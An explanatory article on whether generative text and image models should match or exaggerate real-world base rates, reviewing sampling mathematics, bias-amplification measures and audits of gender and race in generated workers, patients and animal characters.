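# Whether generative models should match real-world base rates or exaggerate them

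## Base rates, output distributions and what it means to exaggerate

A generative model is an AI system that produces new text or images in response to a request. Requests usually omit many details. Someone who wants a picture of a nurse or a story about an engineer rarely specifies gender, race or age, and the model has to fill these in because a picture shows a particular person and a story normally needs a name. An observer can learn very little from one such choice, but over many repetitions of the same request the choices form an *output distribution*, which is how often the model gives each possible answer. Researchers compare it with a *base rate*, the real frequency of a trait in a *reference population*, meaning a stated group, place and date. For example, the share of US nurses in 2025 who are men is a base rate. The two often differ, and people disagree about whether they should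 match.

Suppose users send a model the request "write a short story about an engineer" in 1,000 separate conversations, and 80% of real engineers are men. That round figure is realistic, since women held 19.3% of US architecture and engineering jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

Over 1,000 stories about an engineer, a model that follows the base rate (*matching*) writes about 800 with men and 200 with women, give or take 25 by chance. *Sharpening* makes the common answer more common, and a moderate amount of it gives 940 men. With *modal output*, where the model gives the most common answer nearly every time, all 1,000 engineers are men. A developer might instead pick a *chosen target* on ethical or social grounds, usually parity, with 500 of each. Or the model could avoid the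 choice by replying with a question about what the user wants or by writing a story that never reveals the engineer's gender.

Real models don't keep neatly to one of these five policies. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audited four language models, and two gave every worker in the typical occupation the same gender. A third, Google's Gemini 2.5, made 78% of its engineers women, against 15% in the 2023 labour data. This reverses the real majority and fits none of the five policies.

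### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software randomly draws one according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step (Karan and Du, 2025, *Reasoning with Sampling*). If a model writes 1,000 stories in separate conversations, and each reaches a point where "he" has probability 0.8 and "she" 0.2, about 800 of the stories will be about men. Nothing carries over between conversations, so the model can't even out the count as it goes, and the proportions across the stories come from the probabilities at each step.

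*Temperature* is a setting that reshapes these probabilities before a token is drawn. The software raises each probability to the power 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales them to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 1.

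For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, raising to a power k gives the likelier answer a new share of

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With p = 0.8 and k = 2 (a temperature of one half), the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. In terms of odds, 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1 at k = 2 and 64 to 1 at k = 3. The same formula covers four of the policies above. Matching is k = 1, parity is k = 0, and modal output is the limit as k grows. An even split stays even at any k, but a lopsided occupation quickly loses most of its minority as k rises above 1. Women are 87.3% of US registered nurses in the Bureau's 2025 figures, so 1,000 nurses would include 127 men at the base rate and 21 at k = 2.

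The formula assumes that temperature sharpens the distribution over genders, but temperature acts on tokens. Suppose the story's gender depends on the engineer's first name, and each name is one token. Ten men's names have a probability of 0.08 each, and one woman's name has 0.20. At temperature 1, 80% of the engineers are men. At temperature one half, the probabilities are squared, giving the men's names a combined weight of 0.064 and the woman's name 0.04, so the share of women rises to 38%. Near temperature 0, virtually every engineer has the woman's name. Lowering the temperature makes the output more uniform, but it also reverses the majority because the men's share was spread over more names.

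Karan and Du prove that sharpening whole answers does not give the same result as a low temperature, although people commonly assume that it does. Temperature weighs each token by the total probability of everything that could follow it, whereas sharpening whole answers raises each answer's probability to a power separately, which favours tokens that lead to a few very likely answers. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two-token answers. Answers starting with *a* have a total probability of 0.6, nearly all of it on one answer, and answers starting with *b* have 0.4, split evenly between two. A temperature of one half cuts the total for the *b* answers to 0.31, while squaring the probabilities of whole answers cuts it to 0.21. If stories about male engineers followed one plot and stories about women varied more, sharpening whole stories would reduce women's share more than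 the gender formula predicts.

The probabilities come from training. In initial training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which pulls its probabilities towards the frequencies in that text. In *post-training*, developers train it further on examples of good responses to instructions (instruction tuning) and on judgements of which of two answers is better (preference tuning). A common form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model learns to score answers as people would and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) describes a major goal of post-training as shifting probability towards higher-quality responses. That goal has nothing to do with gender, but *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith,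 Diamant and Trippe, 2025) lists preference tuning among the sources of skewed output, along with imbalanced training data and low-temperature sampling. When preference tuning narrows a model's output to one or a few answers, researchers call this *mode collapse*.

### Measuring the gap

*Entropy*, one of the two main measures used in this literature, describes how varied a distribution is. It is calculated by multiplying each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adding up the results and dropping the minus sign. Entropy is 0.72 bits for 80% men and 20% women, 1 bit for two equal groups (the maximum for two groups) and 0 for a single group.

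*Total-variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's shares in the two distributions. For 80/20 and 94/6, it is (0.14 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.14. With only two groups, it equals the gap in either group's share.

| Policy | k | Men | Women | Entropy (bits) | Distance from the base rate |
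|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1 | 800 | 200 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Sharpening | 2 | 940 | 60 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Modal output | no limit | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Parity | 0 | 500 | 500 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Asking, or leaving gender open | – | – | – | – | – |

Neither total-variation distance nor entropy determines which output is better. Parity lies farther from the base rate than a set of 1,000 men does, but few people would conclude that parity is the worse outcome. Entropy ignores which group is larger. Gemini's output of 78% women engineers has an entropy of 0.76, higher than the 0.61 of a workforce with 15% women. On entropy alone, the output looks like a slightly more varied version of reality, even though the total-variation distance between the two is 0.63.

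A single occupation also can't show whether a model exaggerates differences *between* occupations. If a model adds ten percentage points to the share of women in every occupation, the result is a *shift*, and the gap between engineering and nursing stays the same. *Exaggeration* widens the gaps between occupations. For example, an occupation with 80% men goes to 94% and one with 20% men goes to 6%, while one at 50% doesn't change. Van der Linden and colleagues separate the two effects by regressing the model's shares on the real shares across occupations. The intercept captures the shift, and a slope above 1 means that the model widens real differences.

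A model can favour the under-represented group on average and still exaggerate the stereotype, or keep its ordering. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) collected 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations from each of ten models. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. Despite this large shift towards women, the order of the occupations from most male to most female still followed gender stereotypes.

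### One guess against a thousand stories

Suppose 80% of engineers are men, and someone has to guess the gender of an engineer picked at random. Always guessing "man" is wrong 20% of the time. Randomly guessing "man" 80% of the time and "woman" 20% of the time is wrong 32% of the time, because the guesser says "man" about a woman 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2) and "woman" about a man another 16%.

Psychologists call these strategies *maximising* and *probability matching*, and have long treated matching as a standard example of irrational choice. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) give the example of two buttons that pay out on 70% and 30% of trials: maximising wins 70% of the time, and matching wins 58%. They call it *over-matching* when people choose the better button more often than it pays out, but not always. They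 measure this by the drop in entropy from the real outcomes to the person's choices. Sharpening is over-matching in an output distribution, and the same measure applies directly.

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even an optimal classifier can predict the majority label nearly always when the data are only slightly skewed, if the other evidence barely separates the cases. For example, with a 51 to 49 split and no other evidence, the best guess in every case is the majority label.

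This problem appeared in machine translation before it appeared in chatbots. Translation systems usually search for the single most probable translation instead of sampling one, because search scores much better on the standard automatic measure of quality. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on German-to-English translation, with the search system's training stopped early so that both systems had the same quality score. Sampling recovered "she" in 35% of the places where it belonged and "her" in 33%, while search recovered them in 4% and 2%. In translation into German, search pushed the output towards the more frequent pronoun "sie", which can mean "she", "they" or "you", so the effect wasn't a preference for men as such.

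Translation has a right answer because the source text is about somebody. The engineer in a story is invented, so making that engineer a man or a woman isn't an error, and the 20% and 32% error rates don't apply. But across 1,000 stories, a rule that always picks the majority removes women completely. The best policy for a single guess is therefore not the best policy for a population of answers, at least if that population is supposed to resemble a real one. Each reader may see only one story, though, and whether that reader should get a typical engineer or a random draw from the real distribution is a question of values that the arithmetic doesn't settle.

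### Exaggerated compared with what?

The word "amplification" is slippery because authors measure it against different things: the world, the model's training data, and people's beliefs about the world.

Comparing a model's outputs with the real world requires a reference population, and "engineer" covers several with different base rates. Women are 11.2% of US mechanical engineers, 21.8% of civil engineers and 24.9% of chemical engineers in the 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If 20% of the engineers a model depicts are women, its output is close to the figure for civil engineering and well above the one for mechanical engineering. The base rates would also differ in another country or decade.

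In machine learning, bias amplification usually means something narrower. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) defines it as a model's tendency to amplify the biases in its training data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out that a score of zero on Wang and Russakovsky's measure means the model is exactly as biased as the data, not that it is unbiased.

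Even the training data can supply more than one baseline. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public training data. Women appear in 25% of the training images whose captions mention an engineer, but in only 10% of the generated images of engineers. That is 15 points of amplification, measured by distance from an even split. But captions often state a person's gender, especially when it is unexpected for the job. Gender was stated in the captions of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. Among engineer captions that leave gender out, as the request does, women are 10% of the images, and the amplification disappears. Across 62 occupations, average amplification fell from 12.6 points to 8.7 with gender-free captions, and to 4.4 when the researchers also picked captions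 worded like the requests.

Both comparisons are legitimate. The narrow one tests whether the model distorts what it learned about requests of this kind, while the broad one tests whether the share of women is lower in the output than in the training images. Neither compares the output with the workforce. A generator whose engineers were 20% women would be within a percentage point of the US labour figure but would still amplify the imbalance in its training images, where 25% of engineers are women.

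People's beliefs are the remaining baseline, and they are fairly accurate. *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms* (Garnham, Doehren and Gygax, 2015) compared perceived gender ratios with real ones, taken mostly from UK government data. The averages were similar and the correlation was high, with some notable exceptions. *Gender representation begets gender representation* reports a correlation of 0.89 between people's average estimates and the actual shares. People could still be exaggerating systematically, because someone who stretched every difference between occupations by the same factor would still get the order right.

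A model can track beliefs more closely than facts. In the study by Chen and colleagues, all ten models' rankings of occupations were closer to human stereotype ratings than to US labour statistics. This result is suggestive at best, because the margin was small for some models and the ratings came from a 2003 study, while the labour data were twenty years newer. Stereotype ratings also aren't quite the same as estimates of numbers. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, asked for estimates directly, with questions such as how many out of 10 firefighters are men.

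*Calibration* most often refers to a model's confidence in factual answers, as in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Smith and colleagues instead use the word to mean that the share of a model's outputs in some class equals a desired value. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) similarly uses it for outputs that follow an intended distribution. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines calibration by comparing a model's probabilities with the distribution of its training text. Under this definition, a uniform distribution always counts as calibrated, so in the engineers example both 800 men and 500 men would be calibrated, but 940 would not.

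A model can exaggerate in the output sense without exaggerating at all in the confidence sense. It could correctly put the chance that a random engineer is a man at 80% and still make the engineer a man in all 1,000 stories it writes.

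## Audits of language models against real-world statistics

In an *audit*, researchers estimate a model's output distribution by giving it the same request many times, each time in a new conversation, and counting the answers. The result depends on the wording of the request, how the researchers infer gender or race from an answer, and which official figures they choose for comparison.

### How an audit works

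Van der Linden and colleagues used a single prompt, "Generate a profile for: [occupation] in the United States". Naming the country fixes the reference population, which many audits leave open. The models filled in a form with seven fields, including name, gender, ethnicity and salary. The researchers collected 10,000 profiles for each of 41 occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium, and 1,000 for each from DeepSeek V3.1, all at the default temperature. (They report over 1.5 million personas in total, but these numbers multiply to about 1.27 million.) With 10,000 profiles, chance typically moves a group's share by less than one percentage point. The researchers compared the shares with US labour figures for 2023.

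Gender is easy to count in forms that have a field for it, but harder to count in stories. Chen and colleagues ran each main character's name through a classifier, which agreed with their own labels for 98.8% of a sample of 3,000 stories. Other researchers count words such as "he" and "she", which requires either software that identifies whom each pronoun refers to or a rule for discarding texts that contain both.

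The last step is a regression across occupations, which van der Linden and colleagues adapted from a 2015 study of image search by Kay and colleagues. For gender it has the form

$$\log\frac{m}{1-m} = \alpha + \beta\,(r - r_{\text{median}})$$

Here *r* is the real share of women in an occupation, *m* is the model's share, and the median real share is about 36%. In an occupation with exactly that share, the last term is zero, so α alone gives the model's share. GPT-4's α of −0.13 converts to 47% women, and the shift is the 10.7 points by which this exceeds the real figure.

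β measures exaggeration. It relates log-odds to shares, so the value for a model that matched the workforce would be about 4.3 near the median occupation, and not 1. GPT-4's β is 14.9. On its fitted curve, an occupation with 20% women in reality has 7% in the output, and one with 50% has 88%. GPT-4 therefore adds women on the whole while removing most of them from the occupations where they are already rare.

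Van der Linden and colleagues also convert β into an ordinary slope, which for gender is only 1.05 to 1.19 across the four models. A curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends can have an average slope close to 1, so these figures probably understate how much the models exaggerate the gender split in occupations with a fairly even mix.

### One gender per occupation

| Model | Share of the more common gender, typical occupation | Shift for women at the median occupation (points) | β |
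|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99% | +10.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | −7.6 | 6.8 |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | +6.9 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | +9.1 | 27.6 |
| All four pooled | – | −6.1 | 13.3 |

The clearest result is that gender varies less in the models' output than in the labour data. Gender entropy in the labour data averages 0.66 bits per occupation, about that of an 83 to 17 split. The averages for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral are between 0.15 and 0.30 bits, equivalent to splits between 98 to 2 and 95 to 5. Gemini averages 0.45 bits, but it still gives more than 90% of the workers the same gender in 20 of the 41 occupations.

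This is close to modal output, but the majority gender in a model's output is not always the real one. It is wrong in 27 of the 164 pairings of an occupation with a model. Twenty of those reversals turn a mostly male occupation into a mostly female one, and seven do the opposite. Women are 23% of US chefs, but they made up 59% to 100% of the chefs produced by the four models. Three of the four also produced mostly women for chemists and doctors. Gemini accounts for ten of the reversals, including software developers (20% women in reality, 85% in the output). Van der Linden and colleagues link these reversals to tuning for diversity, which Google had discussed publicly after its image generator's failures in 2024.

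Sharpening the real proportions by raising them to a power never changes which group is larger, so a model that only sharpened the labour statistics would produce no reversals. These models are therefore sharpening some other distribution, which has the same majority group as the workforce in five cases out of six.

The pooled estimate in the table's last row, −6.1 points, is hard to reconcile with the rows above it, where three of the four models have a positive shift and the simple average is +4.8 points. It also conflicts with the paper's discussion and conclusion, which describe an over-representation of women. The choice of regression seems to explain part of the discrepancy. The main estimates come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to outlying occupations, and it estimates Gemini's share of women at the median occupation as 28%. The coefficients of an ordinary regression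 in the appendix imply 37%, one point above the real share. The overall shift for women is therefore uncertain, at least for Gemini and for the pooled estimate. The entropies, the reversals and the gaps for single occupations come from direct counts, so they don't depend on the pooled estimate.

The same profiles also understate the real pay gap between men and women. In the 25 occupations for which the Bureau publishes earnings by gender, men earn a median of $7,592 more than women. The median gap is zero in three of the four models and $750 in Gemini. The models appear to base salary on the job, regardless of the gender they have just assigned.

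### Race

Averaged over occupations and models, White workers are underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers are overrepresented by 17 and Asian workers by 12. The errors are much larger for some occupations. All four models overstate the Hispanic share of housekeepers by roughly 48 points, and Gemini makes 99.9% of them Hispanic. Mistral overstates the Asian share of biologists by 87 points, and DeepSeek overstates the Asian share of librarians by nearly as much.

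Black workers started from a much smaller share, so nine points is a more severe distortion for them than it may seem next to the other three. In an occupation where about 11% of real workers are Black, the fitted curves of all four models give well under 1%. The ordinary regression gives slightly more, but still only about 2% or less. GPT-4 keeps Black workers in a few occupations, mainly security guard and bus driver. The slope for Black workers is far below 1 because the models include almost none of them across the whole range of occupations, not because the models soften stereotypes, as a low slope would usually suggest.

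Some of the 31-point gap in the White share must come from a difference in labeling, though it is hard to say how much. The Bureau counts Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so it can count a worker as both Hispanic and White. The models could also give two labels, but they did so in fewer than 1% of profiles. Among cooks, the official figures imply that about a third of workers fall under more than one label. When a model labels a Hispanic and White cook only as Hispanic, that cook is missing from its White share but would be included in the Bureau's. The labeling difference can hardly explain the 84-point fall in the White share of Mistral's biologists.

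Gemini's racial mix, like the gender mix of its engineers, is about as varied as the real one but has very different proportions. Its average entropy for race is 1.26 bits, compared with 1.32 in the workforce, but its share of White people is 44 percentage points below the workforce's at the median occupation, the largest shortfall of the four models.

### Stories instead of forms

A model trained to avoid stereotypes may fill in a form that asks for gender and ethnicity differently from how it would write a story, because the form explicitly mentions both. Researchers have often used set puzzles instead, such as the sentences of Kotek and colleagues (2023), in which "she" could refer to either a doctor or a nurse, but these puzzles also make it clear what is being tested. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking for a story opening with a named main character in a given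 occupation, without mentioning gender.

All ten models wrote too many women compared with the labour data, with the average share of men 14 to 29 percentage points too low, depending on the model. In the median occupation, men were less than 20% of the characters, compared with 47% in the real workforce. Each model wrote only 75 stories per occupation, so the share for a single occupation can be off by around ten points through chance alone, but such errors would average out over 106 occupations.

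Chen and colleagues compared the rankings of occupations using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of items the same way and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. For Gemma 2 27B, a small open model from Google, tau was 0.62 with the labour data and 0.72 with human stereotype ratings. This means the model ordered about 81% of pairs the same way as the labour data and 86% the same way as the ratings. For GPT-4o, the two values were nearly the same, at 0.54 and 0.57.

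Part of the gap may come from the labour data. For example, the Bureau has one category for writers and authors, while the stereotype ratings treat them as two occupations. Coarser categories create ties, which limit how well any detailed ranking can agree with the official one. This is another reason to be cautious about the claim that models follow beliefs more closely than facts. But the finding that the order stays stereotypical is solid, since tau is well above zero for every model.

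Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training produced the surplus of women. As evidence, they ran the same test on GPT-2 XL, which predates heavy post-training, and 82% of its characters were men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, training data and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

### Following one model from its training text

A better test compares versions of the same model. In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used OLMo 7B. Because its training data is public, they could measure gender in the training text as well as in three versions of the model: the base model, which has only learned to predict that text, a version with instruction tuning, and a final version with preference tuning as well. For the training text, they took 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and looked for sentences that mentioned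 the occupation together with words such as "she" or "father".

Women were scarcer in the training text than in the US workforce, and only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model lowered women's share by a further 8.5 percentage points on average. After instruction tuning, their share was 10.5 points higher than in the training text. After preference tuning, it was 27.1 points higher, and women were the majority in most occupations. For architects, drafters and engineers, the share of women was roughly 19% in the training text, 12% in the base model and 70% in the final model.

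Post-training increased the share of women much more in some occupations than in others. In the final model, their share had risen by about 51 points in engineering and 52 in the sciences, but by only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair. This made scientists, but not mechanics, very likely to be women. The uneven increase would explain how the stories in Chen and colleagues' study could contain so many women and still keep occupations in their stereotypical order.

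The jump between the base model and the tuned ones may not be due to tuning alone, because the two kinds of model got different prompts. A base model can only continue a text, so it received openings such as "On a typical day, the…". The tuned models received instructions, most of which asked for a description of a particular person. The counting rule may also matter, since Thaler and colleagues discarded every text that contained both male and female words, or neither. Still, the two tuned versions had the same prompts and differed by about 17 points, so something in the later stage, which used preference data, increased the share of women.

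Temperature had little effect. Thaler and colleagues tried 23 prompts and four sampling settings, which together explained at most 2.7% of the variation in women's share. But sharpening lowers women's share in male-dominated occupations and raises it in female-dominated ones, so an analysis that tests only for an overall rise or fall can miss it.

### An early counterexample

The oldest of these audits, *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021), points to the opposite conclusion. It tested the small version of GPT-2, then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It reversed the usual request by stating the gender in the prompt ("The woman works as a…") and having the model supply the job. The researchers collected 7,000 completions per prompt, scaled the groups to their real sizes in the workforce, and calculated each job's split between men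 and women.

GPT-2's outputs were less segregated by gender than the US workforce. In jobs where women hold under 25% of positions, GPT-2 overstated their share by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and in jobs where they hold over 75%, it understated their share by an average of 6.5 points. This pattern corresponds to a slope below 1 in the regression. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people write more about exceptions, so male nurses and female plumbers appear more often in training text than in life.

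The same completions also badly exaggerate how concentrated people are in a few jobs. Eight jobs cover half of the women and sixteen cover half of the men. Waitresses alone make up 14% of the women, and the top five jobs account for 41%, compared with 17% for the top five in the real workforce. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. If GPT-2 mentions nursing too often for both women and men, too many of its women are nurses, but the mix of men and women among its nurses can stay close to reality.

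So an audit of which genders a model assigns to a job can find flattening where an audit of which jobs it assigns to women finds exaggeration. It also matters that Kirk and colleagues never left the gender up to the model. When Chen and colleagues did so with a larger GPT-2, it wrote mostly about men.

### Patients

The reference population for an invented patient is the people who really have the disease. Teachers of medicine use short case descriptions, or vignettes, and a student who reads only about male heart patients may be slower to recognise a female one. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024), Zack, Lehman and colleagues had GPT-4 write such vignettes, compared the patients with real prevalence, and found that GPT-4 exaggerated the differences between groups. Rheumatoid arthritis is more common in women, but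 97% of GPT-4's patients with it were women, according to *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025). The same paper reports that the tuned version of OLMo, given the same ten prompts 100 times each per disease, produced too many women among its patients with multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis.

Heart disease shows the opposite pattern. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* reports that 90% of the 1,000 heart-failure patients GPT-4 generated were men, compared with about half in reality. The figures for high blood pressure were nearly identical, and GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of 15 conditions. Sharpening can't explain a shift from 50% to 90%, because it exaggerates an existing majority and an even split has none. The model must have learned a skewed picture of heart patients,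 plausibly from decades of writing that treated heart disease as a man's illness.

Audits using other countries' statistics found similar results. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared three Chinese models with Chinese prevalence data. Men are 42% of people with high blood pressure in China, but 79% in the output of Baidu's Ernie. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* compared 250 invented UK patients from each of two OpenAI models with the census. Men were 65% of the patients from GPT-3.5 and 93% of those from a version of the newer GPT-4.

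Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have not fixed this. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, collected 36,000 vignettes on 18 conditions from OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For every condition, the racial mix in both models' vignettes differed significantly from the real one. The largest error was an excess of Black patients, with a median of 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. The audit of occupations found the opposite error, with Black people almost absent from the workers that models invented. Raising the Black share everywhere would therefore help with occupations but make the error for patients worse.

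### Animals, which have no base rate

Labour and disease statistics provide no base rates for animal characters in children's stories. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) chose such characters for *Neutrality Bites* because stories about animals are popular and shape children's ideas of gender, and because human authors stereotype animals even more strongly than people. They also suspected that developers had built safeguards for stories about people at work but not for stories about animals. They had six models write 23,800 continuations of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, varying the animal (seven kinds), the destination and the sampling temperature.

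In 57% of the 23,800 stories, the animal had no gender, because the model wrote "it" or repeated a noun such as "the bear". The animal was male in 41% and female in 2% (513 stories). More than half of the females were cats. Mistral Medium 3.1 wrote nine female characters in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of female animals, at 3.8%. Temperature and destination made little difference.

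No official figure was available, so the researchers used people as the baseline. In an earlier survey with the online magazine *The Pudding*, 1,327 readers had done an almost identical task. They made the animal male in 40% of stories and female in 13%, and left gender out in 47%. On these totals, the models were one-sixth as likely as people to write a female animal.

Every animal in the survey went to the river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories alone. In those stories, 32% of the animals were male and 3% were female. The models wrote fewer male animals than the readers did, and far fewer female ones. Among animals given a gender, 8% were female in the models' stories and 25% in the readers' answers. The models favoured males more strongly than the readers did because avoiding gender removed almost all the females but only some of the males.

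Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, said in *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, 2026) that companies may be using neutrality to avoid bias in ambiguous cases. This is a guess about private training methods. OLMo 3 left out gender in 85% of stories and GPT-5.1 in only 33%, which is consistent with her guess but also with other explanations.

It is also unclear which human baseline to use. The survey respondents were readers of one magazine who volunteered through social media and email. Walsh had earlier examined 300 popular children's books, where cats, ducks and birds leaned slightly female and most other common animals were male, with wolves and frogs male over 90% of the time. In the survey, every animal leaned male. A model that matched the books would therefore differ from one that matched the readers, and neither baseline is as authoritative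 as a labour statistic. Finkley and colleagues want models to spread genders more equally across characters, a target they chose instead of matching either baseline.

### How far the results carry

GPT-4o appears in three of these audits, and the direction of its errors varies. In the stories about workers, its share of men was 19 percentage points too low. In the heart study, it wrote too many men for 11 of the 15 conditions and too many women for the other four. In the animal stories, males outnumbered females by 14 to 1. A claim that a model "favours women" or "favours men" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of request. Even the large audit of occupations used only one template, and van der Linden and colleagues note that small changes in wording can alter such results.

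The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports only men and women, so an audit against its data can't show whether non-binary people appear too rarely. Most of the occupational comparisons also use the American workforce as their benchmark, but only van der Linden and colleagues named the country in the request. If a model writes a story about a farmer and sets it in India, a difference from the US figure isn't clearly an error.

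Models also change faster than audits appear. Some model versions in the occupational audit were no longer available when it was published, so nobody can test them with new prompts. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.1 and OLMo 3, date from late 2025, and their successors may behave quite differently. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the share of male animals rose from 40% to 65%, while the share of female animals fell from 2.8% to 1.8%.

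## Audits of image generators and the effect of guidance

A realistic picture of an engineer nearly always has to show a person, while a story can leave the engineer's gender unstated. Auditors of image generators therefore almost always have someone to classify. Classifying that person is harder, because software or a human rater has to judge gender and race from an invented face.

### Stable Diffusion and its successors

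Three investigations from 2023 set the pattern for later audits. According to *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026), Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 10 prompts, Luccioni and colleagues 30 for each of 146, and Nicoletti and Bass, writing for Bloomberg, 300 for each of 14. All three compared at least some of their results with official statistics. Bianchi and colleagues found that pictures of workers followed historical stereotypes instead of the current workforce, and Luccioni and colleagues found that men and White people were overrepresented across a wide range of jobs.

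In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested whether later versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of publicly downloadable image generators, improved. They prompted four versions for images of 20 occupations, using five wordings for each, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse". Each version generated 20 images per wording, or 100 per occupation, for a total of 8,000 images across all versions. The baseline was US labour data for 2023.

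| Version | Images showing men | Gap in women's share, all 20 occupations (points) | Gap in the 10 "female" occupations (points) | Average distance from an even split (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77% | −27.1 | −41.1 | 28.9 |
| SD 2.1 | 77% | −27.6 | −39.8 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 81% | −31.2 | −45.9 | 32.5 |
| SD 3 Medium | 70% | −20.4 | −26.0 | 29.1 |

SD 3 Medium's output is about seven points closer to the labour data than SD 1.5's, but no closer to an even split, so whether it is an improvement depends on the baseline.

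The errors are also mostly closer to a shift towards men than to an exaggeration of the differences between occupations. Women hold an average of 81% of the jobs in the "female" group and 20% in the "male" group, a difference of 61 points. In SDXL's images they are about 35% and 4%, a difference of about 31 points. The shift is large enough to reverse the majority in some occupations. Women are 82% of US social workers but 22% of those drawn by SD 2.1, and 92% of hair stylists but 31% of those drawn by SDXL.

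Some of the baselines are imprecise. Gupta and Brown put women at 48% of scientists, a figure that covers both physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%). The program DeepFace assigned the gender labels. One author checked 50 of them and agreed with 48. A check that small can't rule out an error rate of 10%, but it would probably have revealed errors large enough to produce gaps of 40 points.

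### Thirteen commercial models

Commercial image generators behave differently from one another. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave 13 models the same 75 prompts in July and August 2025. A third of the prompts described male-dominated jobs, a third female-dominated jobs and a third mixed ones. Each model made one image per prompt.

| | Men in male-dominated jobs | Men in mixed jobs | Men in female-dominated jobs | Amplification score |
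|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labour data | 81% | 50% | 17% | 0 |
| All 13 models | 93% | 68% | 23% | – |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96% | 40% | 4% | +44% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96% | 88% | 16% | +26% |
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 96% | 24% | +20% |
| Imagen 4 Fast (Google) | 88% | 60% | 24% | +1% |
| Titan v2 (Amazon) | 75% | 60% | 20% | −14% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64% | 44% | 38% | −59% |

The score compares distances from an even split. If *m* is the share of men in the images and *r* the share in the labour data, it is

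$$\left(\frac{m-0.5}{r-0.5}-1\right)\times 100$$

Contreras calculated amplification separately for male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, then averaged the two. In male-dominated jobs, 96% of the people Gen-4 generated were men, which is 46 points from an even split. The workforce is 31 points from even, so Gen-4's gap is 48% larger, and that percentage is its amplification. In female-dominated jobs its amplification is about 40%, which gives an average of 44%.

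The score leaves out the mixed jobs, so Recraft V3, which drew men for 24 of the 25 mixed jobs, scores better than Gen-4, whose 75 images were 47% men overall. Gen-4 exaggerates the differences between occupations with hardly any overall shift towards men, while Recraft V3 has a large shift. A negative score can also go with a worse match to reality. Nova Canvas has the best score because it is near parity, but it is 17 points from the labour data in male-dominated jobs and about 20 in female-dominated ones, compared with 15 and 13 for Gen-4.

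Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes and writes that they drew too few men in female-dominated jobs. But on average, men made up 22.5% of the people in the images of those jobs, compared with 17.0% of the workforce. The models drew too many men in all three groups of jobs, and the excess was largest in the mixed group, at about 18 percentage points.

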